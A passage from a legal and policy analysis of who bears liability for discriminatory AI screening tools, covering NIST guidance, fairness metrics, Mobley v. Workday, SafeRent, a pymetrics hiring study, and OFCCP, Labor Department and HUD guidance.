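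NIST's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), still focused on misuse but no longer named discrimination among the excluded risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) noted that the new draft still did not help developers prevent bias, but this time called the limited scope understandable. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives 15 March 2025 as the deadline for comments. Trump revoked the order nearly two months before that date, while the guidance was still a draft.

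Companies therefore probably never had to report bias tests in practice, though the order would have allowed NIST to change that. Such reports would have been of little use to a rejected job applicant anyway, because the Defense Production Act requires the government to keep the information confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

### How NIST's generative AI profile treats bias

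NIST addressed bias in a separate document, the companion to its risk framework that Biden had requested in section 4.1(a)(i)(A). That companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the generative AI profile, is voluntary. The reporting duty referred to guidance under a different provision, section 4.1(a)(ii), so companies did not have to report a bias test just because the profile recommended it.

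The profile lists harmful bias as one of 12 risks, together with "homogenization", meaning output that is too uniform. NIST gives the example of image generators that show too few women or racial minorities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. A model may also work worse in some languages or dialects, which can lead to discriminatory decisions if an organisation trusts it equally for everyone.

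NIST warns that foundation models can act as "bottlenecks", because a flaw in one model can spread to many products. If most hospitals in a city use résumé screeners that rely on the same model, a nurse whom the model underrates may not get an interview at any of them. Human recruiters making separate decisions would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

The suggested tests include giving a model pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Testers can also use prompts with little context, such as "leader", to find out what kind of person the model assumes. For systems that produce a score or a decision, NIST mentions several statistical measures, including these:

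- **Demographic parity** requires the same selection rate for each group.
- **Equal opportunity** requires the same selection rate among the qualified members of each group.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal selection rates among qualified people and also among unqualified people.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A screener selects 70% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It selects 40 people from group A (35 + 5) and 28 from group B (21 + 7). The screener satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity.

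NIST recommends such measures "where appropriate" and does not choose between them or set a passing threshold in its section on fairness, so a vendor with this screener could not tell from the profile whether it had done enough. That flexibility is reasonable in voluntary advice for many industries, but a liability rule would need a clearer standard.

The profile does not firmly divide the work between developers and deployers either. NIST says that an action suitable for one may not suit the other, and leaves organisations to decide. For the fairness tests, it lists deployment, testing and monitoring among the relevant activities, but not development. Yet one of the suggested steps is to review the training data, which a deployer often cannot see. NIST also acknowledges that when a system has many third-party parts, it "may be difficult to attribute issues" to any one of them. Among other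 things, it suggests a contract that lets the customer evaluate the supplier's processes. If the supplier agrees, this would give a bank some of the access it needs for the checks in section 8(a).

NIST is now revising the main framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on the framework's page, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

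### Should responsibility lie upstream or downstream?

The order did not settle how the liabilities of model providers, application developers and users relate to one another. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had listed this as an open question, and scholars still disagree about it.

Developers know how they built a system, and a correction made during development can benefit every customer. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) relies on model multiplicity, the finding that developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate at a task but affect groups differently. The paper says a team that looks for a less discriminatory model will therefore almost always find one. It recommends that developers document this search, including the alternatives they rejected and why.

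The paper makes a good argument for keeping records during development, but a weaker one for holding vendors liable. Its recommendation is about a company's own engineers, so it fits a bank that builds its own credit model better than a hospital chain that buys a résumé screener. The paper presents Colorado's 2024 law as a sign that states are moving towards holding developers responsible.

Some arguments for holding developers liable depend on what they knew. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* reports legal scholar Tal Zarsky's view that using biased data negligently or recklessly is a form of intentional discrimination. This theory stretches the usual meaning of intent a long way, because a developer that ignored obvious bias could be liable for disparate treatment even if nobody wanted to exclude anyone.

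*Operational Agency* (2026) uses Workday, a software company facing a lawsuit over its hiring tools, as an example of a "neutral vendor", a company that claims to have supplied only a passive tool. Federal regulators had warned employers that they could be liable for discrimination by such tools, and the paper argues that these warnings also put vendors on notice. If courts agree, guidance for deployers could help a rejected applicant build a case against a developer, even though the guidance binds neither deployers nor developers.

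The main argument for downstream responsibility is that deployers make the decisions that affect people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) also starts from model multiplicity but proposes a duty for organisations that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit. Before deploying a system with disparate effects, they would have to search for a less discriminatory one and adopt it. The paper argues that these organisations have more resources and are better placed to search. A person who sues them usually has no access to the model and cannot test alternatives.

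Deployers also make choices that a developer cannot fully test in advance. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* points out that a lender can change a model's fairness statistics just by changing the score that applicants need. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) adds that harm can come from how a user customises a system. In one experiment, its researchers generated résumés for 250 fictional applicants for a social work job in New York, then used a language model to simulate an employer who relied on AI summaries of the résumés. A developer that tests only the summaries may miss discrimination that appears when an employer uses them to choose whom to interview.

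Whoever carries the duty may find that some ways of reducing disparities are themselves illegal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* cites scholars who warn that courts' traditional view of discrimination would rule out many technical fairness methods. For example, a vendor that equalised selection rates by setting a lower passing score for one race would be treating applicants differently because of race. A workable liability rule would have to make clear which corrections are lawful.

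A compromise is to divide liability according to how the harm arises. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would make the operator of an automated parking garage responsible if someone gets in with a fake licence plate. If a system keeps learning from its users, the developer and deployer would be jointly liable for the resulting risks. A deployer that adapts an open model would be liable first. The paper's examples mostly involve attacks and corrupted data, but its scheme can also apply to hiring. An employer and a vendor would share responsibility for a screening tool that learns from recruiters' past choices, since both influence what it learns.

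Under the same proposal, developers could avoid liability only if they disclosed enough about what went into their systems. Unlike the order, this would give them a strong incentive to share the information their customers need to check for bias.

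## Who is liable under the civil rights laws the order relied on?

The main federal civil rights statutes place duties on organisations in particular roles, such as employers and creditors. They do not mention AI, developers or deployers, but the organisation in the regulated role is usually the deployer. A rejected applicant can therefore normally sue the employer, landlord or lender that turned them down, whatever software it used. Suing the vendor requires a further legal argument, which some courts have accepted. Claims against model developers are almost untested.

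### Whom each statute covers

Three statutes cover most job discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with disabilities. All three apply to employers and employment agencies and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, as Judge Rita Lin explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Employers are exempt if they have fewer than 15 workers, or fewer than 20 under the age discrimination law.

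The central provision of the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or another protected trait. It does not specify who can be liable. Landlords are the usual defendants, but the wording could also allow a claim against a company whose screening report leads a landlord to reject someone. Separate provisions cover mortgage lending and discriminatory advertisements, and the advertising provision applies to publishers as well as landlords.

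The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors, mainly businesses that regularly extend or arrange credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, adds anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is plainly a creditor, but the seller probably is not unless it also helps decide individual applications, as some financial technology companies do for partner banks. Even then, under Regulation B, the seller is not liable for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before becoming involved.

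| Statute | Whom it covers | Disparate impact claims | Route to a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Yes, in the text of the statute | As the employer's agent |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | The same groups | Yes for employees, disputed for job applicants | As the employer's agent |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | The same groups | Yes | As the employer's agent |
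| Fair Housing Act | Anyone who makes housing unavailable, with some exemptions | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling | Directly, though courts disagree |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Disputed, with no Supreme Court ruling | Only if the vendor takes part in credit decisions |

### How a disparate impact case works

Most lawsuits over biased software rely on disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent. Under Title VII, the case has three steps:

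1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity for a protected group.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

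Courts follow a similar sequence under the Fair Housing Act. Claims under the age discrimination law are easier for employers to defend against. Under Supreme Court rulings from 2005 and 2008, an employer wins if it proves that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a customer service job, and the employer's résumé screener passes 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). The **impact ratio** is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.6. That is well below the 0.8 benchmark in federal guidelines from 1978, known as the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

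A low ratio can also arise by chance, so the size of the sample matters. The usual test, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* set it out, divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary through luck alone. Across both groups, 96 of 400 applicants passed, or 24%. The calculation is:

z = (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.12 / 0.0427 ≈ 2.8

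The conventional threshold is 1.96. If men and women were equally likely to pass, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If only 50 men and 50 women had applied and passed at the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be 1.4 standard errors. With 2,000 of each and pass rates of 30% and 27%, the ratio would be 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap would be 2.1 standard errors. In technical assistance published in May 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and warned that a tool can satisfy it and still be unlawful.

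Suppose the screener gives extra points for an unbroken work history, and women more often have gaps. At the second step, the employer would need evidence that these points predict performance in this job, such as data showing that higher-scoring employees resolve more customer complaints.

At the third step, an expert for the women might remove the points for unbroken employment and find that the new version predicts performance as well as the old one. If the new version passes 60 men and 50 women, the ratio rises to 0.83. An employer that refuses to switch could lose, and the court could order back pay and an end to the practice. Title VII allows punitive damages and compensation for distress only in cases of intentional discrimination.

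The evidence for the last two steps is often in the vendor's hands, and the applicant may not even know that a screener exists.

### The employer's position

The law is most settled for employers. They cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring to someone else, a principle that the US District Court for the Northern District of California traced to a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In its 2023 technical assistance, the EEOC applied this principle to software. It told employers that they could be responsible for a discriminatory selection tool even if a vendor had designed or run it. The EEOC suggested asking the vendor whether it had checked the tool for adverse impact, but said that employers could still be liable if the vendor wrongly assured them the tool was fair. The Labor Department took the same position in its later guide for federal contractors.

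In practice, employers are also the easiest to sue. An applicant knows which company rejected them, and a claim against that company does not require showing who controlled the software.

An employer that loses such a case may find it difficult to make the vendor share the cost. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to recover a share from a union that was also to blame. The same reasoning probably applies to vendors, so an employer could recover only what its contract provides. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, advises employers to review their contracts for audit rights and for indemnification, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses. A large employer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

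### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as an agent

The leading case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023, he sued Workday but not the employers.

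The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", but it allowed him to try again (Law and the Workplace, 2024). In the new complaint, he added the theories that Workday was an agent of the employers and that it was an "indirect employer".

The EEOC then asked to file a brief on his side and, according to the law firm Seyfarth, urged the court to let the case continue. Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's blog, reports that the commission argued in April 2024 that the developer of a screening tool could be liable as an employment agency or as an agent. The 2023 AI order did not assign the commission any task by name, so this brief was probably its most direct contribution on who is liable for biased AI. The brief did not bind the court, which accepted only one of the two theories.

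In her July 2024 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin based the agent theory on the words "any agent" in the statutes and on appeals courts elsewhere that had held outside companies liable when employers gave them traditional functions such as hiring. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers gave it such a function, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' own criteria. Lin saw no difference between software and people doing this work. She cited a 1982 case in which an appeals court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women, and reasoned that the administrator should not escape liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same thing.

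She also explained the theory's limits. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and excludes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider does not become an agent by delivering the rejections. A vendor's risk of liability therefore depends on what its product does, and is greater if the product ranks people by criteria it has learned than if it applies a rule the employer wrote.

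Workday's broadest objection was that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII or the age law. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but also rejected it on the merits. The Ninth Circuit wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and reasoned that an employer already liable for its supervisors would keep them from discriminating. Workday, by contrast, is a large company, and Mobley had not alleged that its customers closely controlled its algorithms.

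Lin supported this with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Without agent liability, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers have no discriminatory intent. The example is persuasive, but the gap it shows is narrower than it seems, because applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim against the employers.

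Lin dismissed Mobley's employment agency claim for good, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination by race and age, because under Ninth Circuit precedent, a company's knowledge that its policy would hurt a protected group is not enough to prove intent. That precedent makes it harder to adopt some scholars' proposal to treat negligent or reckless use of biased data as disparate treatment.

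The disparate impact claims survived because more than 100 rejections, some in the middle of the night, made it plausible that the software was at fault. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Mobley in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people over 40 to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result must not have been a recommendation to hire, and either Workday must have passed that result to the employer or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically.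 Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Lin answered that one feature, Candidate Skills Match, rates applicants as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation.

Workday also said that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep the applicants uninformed. She also held that applicants could seek a change in Workday's practices without proving they would have got the job, because the injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Claims for money would depend more on each person's qualifications.

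Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes Trump's order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The ruling came about three weeks after that order, but Mobley's claim could continue because he was a private plaintiff.

Workday then challenged the age claim, arguing that the age law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, as the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), and found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive. The Ninth Circuit could still side with the other appeals courts. Lin refused to allow an immediate appeal in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page, so the Ninth Circuit's decision may be years away. The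 deadline to join the age claim was 7 March 2026, according to a notice carried by the radio station KCCR, and more than 15,000 people joined.

In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed, including those of people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that the judge relied on allegations that Workday had taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that it could not be liable if its customers were not. According to Duane Morris, Lin answered that under California law an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. If that view stands, it could matter as much as the federal ruling, because many AI vendors are based in California.

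Law360 reported at the start of June that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. Vendors that test their tools openly create evidence against themselves, so this gives them an incentive to test through their lawyers, which may let them keep the results from the people who most need them.

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to turn the case into a class action. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workforces and so may reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024.

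Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog report on the two filings, summarises its main arguments:

- Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".
- Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
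- For most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday's side produced contains none, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

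The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs receive a rejection or no answer, with or without AI. A useful test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at each type of employer. But the plaintiffs carry the burden of proof, and without data on age it is hard to see how they can complete even the first step of a disparate impact case. The argument about configuration is also serious. If each employer configures the tool differently, Lin may have to decide for each one whether Workday acted as an agent, and few applicants could afford such a case alone. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

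### SafeRent: a vendor under the Fair Housing Act

The main housing case against a vendor, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, has already ended. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have covered most of her rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, below the 443 that the property manager required. Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but did not account for the value of vouchers. They argued that it therefore had an unlawful disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters, who have lower credit scores on average and are more likely to use vouchers.

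SafeRent replied that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because landlords make the decisions. The Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development disagreed in a joint statement to the court in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the AI order. In July 2023, the federal district court in Massachusetts let the housing claim against SafeRent proceed. The plaintiffs did not need an agent theory like Mobley's, because the act's ban on making housing unavailable is not limited to landlords.

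The parties settled, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed to stop showing its score for five years in certain reports on voucher holders unless an outside organisation had validated the score. That change probably affected more renters than the money did, since a landlord who no longer sees a score has to look at the applicant's record. But a settlement sets no precedent, and no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

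In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, also decided in July 2023, a federal judge reached the opposite result, ruling after a trial that a screening company was not liable under the Fair Housing Act for a report on a disabled man's criminal record. The landlord had chosen the screening criteria and made the decision. As in *Mobley*, much depends on whether the vendor supplies a judgement or only applies the customer's settings. SafeRent is easier to hold responsible than CoreLogic because it calculated a score by its own method.

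### Could an applicant reach the model developer?

Neither *Mobley* nor *SafeRent* involved a claim against a company for supplying a general AI model to a vendor, so the law on such claims must mostly be inferred. In the earlier example, a hospital chain gave part of its hiring work to a vendor whose résumé screener runs on another company's language model. The hospital chain may have no contract with the model's developer and may not know who the developer is. The developer would argue that it resembles the spreadsheet maker in Lin's example, because it sells a general tool and nobody delegated hiring to it.

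The comparison is imperfect because a spreadsheet sorts by the rule the user enters, whereas a language model may supply the judgement itself. If a small employer pastes 50 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the model performs the kind of function that made Workday a plausible agent. Lin's reasoning would help the applicant because it concerns what the tool does. But agency also requires that the employer delegated the task to the company, and a developer that offers the same model for every purpose could deny accepting any role in hiring. That defence would be weaker for a developer that markets its model for recruitment.

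State law against helping others to discriminate is another possible basis for liability. In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied California's rule, which requires the plaintiff to show that the employer discriminated and that the helper knew of the violation and gave substantial help. The court dismissed Mobley's claim because he had not identified a discriminating employer or shown that Workday knew of one. A model developer is further from the employer's decision, and so even less likely to know of a violation.

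A model developer's liability is no clearer under credit and housing law. A developer that never sees a loan application hardly participates in the credit decision. Under the Fair Housing Act, a renter would have to show that the underlying model, rather than the vendor's design or the landlord's threshold, made the home unavailable.

### When many employers use one vendor

Civil rights law usually examines one employer and one job at a time. The study by Bommasani and colleagues shows what this approach can miss when many employers rely on the same vendor. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, an assessment company, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the findings. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's tools also used pymetrics assessments,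 but Workday told the court that its own feature only connects employers to outside tools.

Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

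Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The researchers then applied the rule and the significance test to each position separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, and those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications. If the models in the affected positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have passed.

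The disparities are notable because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and because games, unlike résumés, do not reveal a person's name or college. But the disparities do not prove that any employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell whether the models predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory version existed, so their evidence covers only the first step of a legal case. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Only about a third of those who gave a country were in the United States, so the study applies an American benchmark to many jobs that American law may not cover.

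The study also measured how often applicants were recommended for none of the positions they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, whereas a rough calculation from the average rejection rate suggests about 3% if the decisions had been independent. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, again more than chance would predict. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance also affected their applications to other employers during that time. In 42 cases, different companies also used the same model.

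For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company they applied to closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including job types and countries, so the comparison cannot prove that sharing a vendor caused the whole difference. But it makes it less likely that repeated rejection is just normal in hiring.

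Applying to more jobs reduced the risk of being rejected everywhere, but slowly. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated more realistic choices of jobs, people needed about 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gave applicants a chance that a recruiter would read their application.

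These findings help both sides of a case like *Mobley*. They support the plaintiffs' argument that one vendor can affect a person's prospects across a whole labour market, which no single employer can see. But the disparities varied from job to job, which supports Workday's argument that a court must examine each job separately. In 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to argue that a single system has a net effect across many employers. Measuring the net effect in the pymetrics data would have produced the ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule and hides the worst positions. With more than 150,000 applications from Black applicants, though, even that gap is far too large to be chance, and a court may rely on statistical significance.

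Some applicants who are rejected by every employer would have no civil rights claim. For example, a model might reject them for playing an assessment game too cautiously. Unless that style of play is linked to a protected trait such as age or disability, neither the employers nor the vendor would have violated these statutes.

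## What did agencies tell employers, landlords and lenders to do?

Agencies mostly addressed organisations that use AI, telling them to check their tools for bias and warning that they would still be responsible for tools bought from a vendor. The Labor Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) also advised companies that build such tools. No agency set out separate tasks for the developers of general AI models.

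Nearly everything the agencies published was guidance. The exception was a rule on home valuations, which binds mortgage lenders. Regulators had proposed it four months before Biden signed the order.

### Employers with federal contracts

Section 7.3(a) gave the Secretary of Labor a year to publish guidance on hiring by federal contractors. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department office that enforces contractors' equal-opportunity duties, published it in six months as *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors*, last updated on 29 April 2024.

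OFCCP's main point was that a contractor "cannot delegate" its duties to a vendor. If a vendor's résumé screener rejects women at a higher rate than men, the contractor is responsible for the result and must be able to give investigators records of the tool's impact and validity. OFCCP also said that it did not endorse or certify any vendor's product.

OFCCP described some steps as mandatory under existing rules. Contractors had to keep records of résumé searches, including the search criteria, give OFCCP information about their AI systems on request, and accommodate applicants with disabilities. If a tool had an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnicity, the contractor had to validate it by gathering evidence that its scores relate to the job. The contractor also had to obtain the results of any earlier bias tests, carry out routine independent assessments and explore less discriminatory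 alternatives.

OFCCP described other steps as "promising practices", which it did not expressly require. It advised contractors to tell applicants about the AI, keep meaningful human oversight, and monitor for adverse impact before, during and after use. It also advised them to use contracts that require vendors to keep records and let OFCCP see them, and to check whether a vendor's evidence applies to the jobs they are filling. For example, if a vendor validated its screening tool on call-centre staff, a shipyard would have little evidence that the tool picks good welders.

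Monitoring was not entirely optional in practice, because a contractor that had never measured a tool's impact would have had trouble producing the records OFCCP could demand in an inspection. OFCCP's list of protected traits does not include age, so a contractor worried about a screening tool that marked down older applicants had to look to the laws the EEOC enforces.

### Why two agencies seemed to disagree about vendors

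OFCCP told contractors that the laws it enforces "do not impose separate obligations on vendors". In the same month, the EEOC argued in *Mobley v. Workday* that a vendor could itself be liable for a discriminatory screening tool.

These positions are compatible because they concern different laws. OFCCP enforces duties that apply to companies with federal contracts or subcontracts, and a vendor does not take on those duties just by selling software to such a company. The EEOC enforces the general job discrimination statutes, which also cover employment agencies and, as the EEOC interprets them, employers' agents.

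If the shipyard builds vessels for the Navy and uses a biased screener, OFCCP could act against the shipyard but not the vendor. A rejected applicant could try to sue both under Title VII.

OFCCP did not explain this difference in its guide. A contractor could easily have concluded that vendors had no duties under any federal law, and a vendor could have quoted OFCCP's sentence when a customer asked it to share the legal risk.

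### What Labor asked of developers

Section 6(b) of the order asked the Labor Department for principles and best practices "for employers" on AI and workers' well-being, but the department addressed developers too. It published eight principles on 16 May 2024 (National Law Review, *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?*) and more detailed best practices on 16 October (Wang, Kelley and Young, *DOL Issues Guidance on AI and Worker Well-Being Best Practices*).

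The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* advised developers to carry out impact assessments and commission independent audits of AI that could significantly affect workers, and to publish the results. An assessment should cover the system's purpose, error rates, accessibility and risk of algorithmic discrimination, which the department defined in almost the same words as Executive Order 14091. Developers should also design systems so that employers can monitor them and review past recommendations. If a use is too risky, a developer can prohibit it by contract.

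The department advised employers not to rely solely on AI for significant decisions such as hiring, pay or dismissal. If an AI recommendation is a main basis for such a decision, the department said, the employer should explain its role in plain language and let affected workers appeal to a person. It also advised both developers and employers to audit a system for disparate impact before deployment and publish the results.

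This division of work makes sense because a vendor can test a résumé screener across many customers' data before selling it, and an employer can then test it on its own applicants. But if the vendor's audit found no problem and the employer's did, the department said only that the employer should reduce the impact or use a different tool.

The document had little force. The department stated that it was not binding and did not interpret any statute, and that employers could commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices.

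The department also did not distinguish vendors from model developers. A company that trains a general language model could argue that it does not bring "worker-impacting AI" to market, because its customers decide whether to use the model for hiring.

### Landlords and tenant-screening companies

Section 7.3(c) required HUD to issue guidance on tenant screening and digital advertising within 180 days. HUD dated both documents 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline, and released them on 2 May.

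In the first document, HUD (2024) described a tenant-screening industry of hundreds of companies that earns about $1 billion a year. These companies match applicants to credit, eviction and criminal records, and often give the landlord a score or a recommendation.

HUD interpreted the Fair Housing Act to mean that it can apply to anyone who plays a major part in a housing decision, even if someone else makes the final choice. A landlord is responsible for its decisions even if it has outsourced most of the screening. If the screening company acts as the landlord's agent, the landlord is also liable for the company's discrimination, even if unaware of it.

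The screening company can be liable as well. HUD said that a company often has enough influence over the decision to be liable when it supplies a score, a recommendation or even an implied opinion about an applicant's records, especially if it helped to choose or weigh the criteria. A disclaimer generally does not protect it. HUD relied partly on the 2023 ruling that let the case against SafeRent proceed, and acknowledged in a footnote that CoreLogic had won at trial in the same month as that ruling.

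HUD advised landlords to publish their screening policies and to make their own decision when a report recommends rejection. It gave screening companies more technical tasks:

- They should check whether a model's inputs include protected traits or close substitutes for them, such as postcodes that track race.
- They should test the model's results for unjustified disparities and choose models simple enough to explain and correct.
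- They should list the records behind a negative recommendation and let applicants challenge them.
- They should let landlords set the criteria, and either offer no default standards or make the least exclusionary option the default.

CoreLogic escaped liability largely because the landlord had set the screening criteria, so a screening company that follows HUD's advice to let landlords choose the criteria also strengthens its own legal defence. A small landlord who guesses at a sensible cut-off then takes on more of the risk. HUD partly dealt with this by telling companies not to offer options that are likely to discriminate, such as searching an applicant's criminal record without any time limit.

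HUD was most critical of credit scores. It cited research showing that more than half of white households have scores above 700, compared with 21% of Black households. A landlord who required a score above 700 would therefore accept Black households at less than 42% of the rate for white households, below the 80% benchmark that agencies use in hiring.

HUD also said that credit scores were designed to predict loan defaults, and that it knew of no study showing they predict whether someone will be a good tenant. If no such evidence exists, a landlord would struggle to justify the disparity in court. HUD exempted any future score whose designers can show that it predicts tenants' behaviour. As a less discriminatory alternative, it suggested programming screening software to ignore credit history for applicants with housing vouchers.

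### Housing advertisements and online platforms

In its second document, HUD (2024) described three stages at which an advertisement's audience can become skewed.

A platform may let advertisers select or exclude categories of users, such as parents or residents of certain neighbourhoods. An advertiser can also upload a list of people and ask the platform to find others like them. If a property manager uploads a list of current tenants, and most are white and childless, the platform may build a larger audience with the same profile.

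Third, the platform's own algorithm determines which eligible users see the advertisement. HUD gave the example of a mortgage lender that selects an entire metropolitan area to avoid discrimination, but the algorithm predicts who is likely to respond and shows the advertisement only in richer, whiter neighbourhoods. HUD also cited research finding that advertisements often cost more to show to women, so an advertiser that wants cheap views may reach mostly men without intending to.

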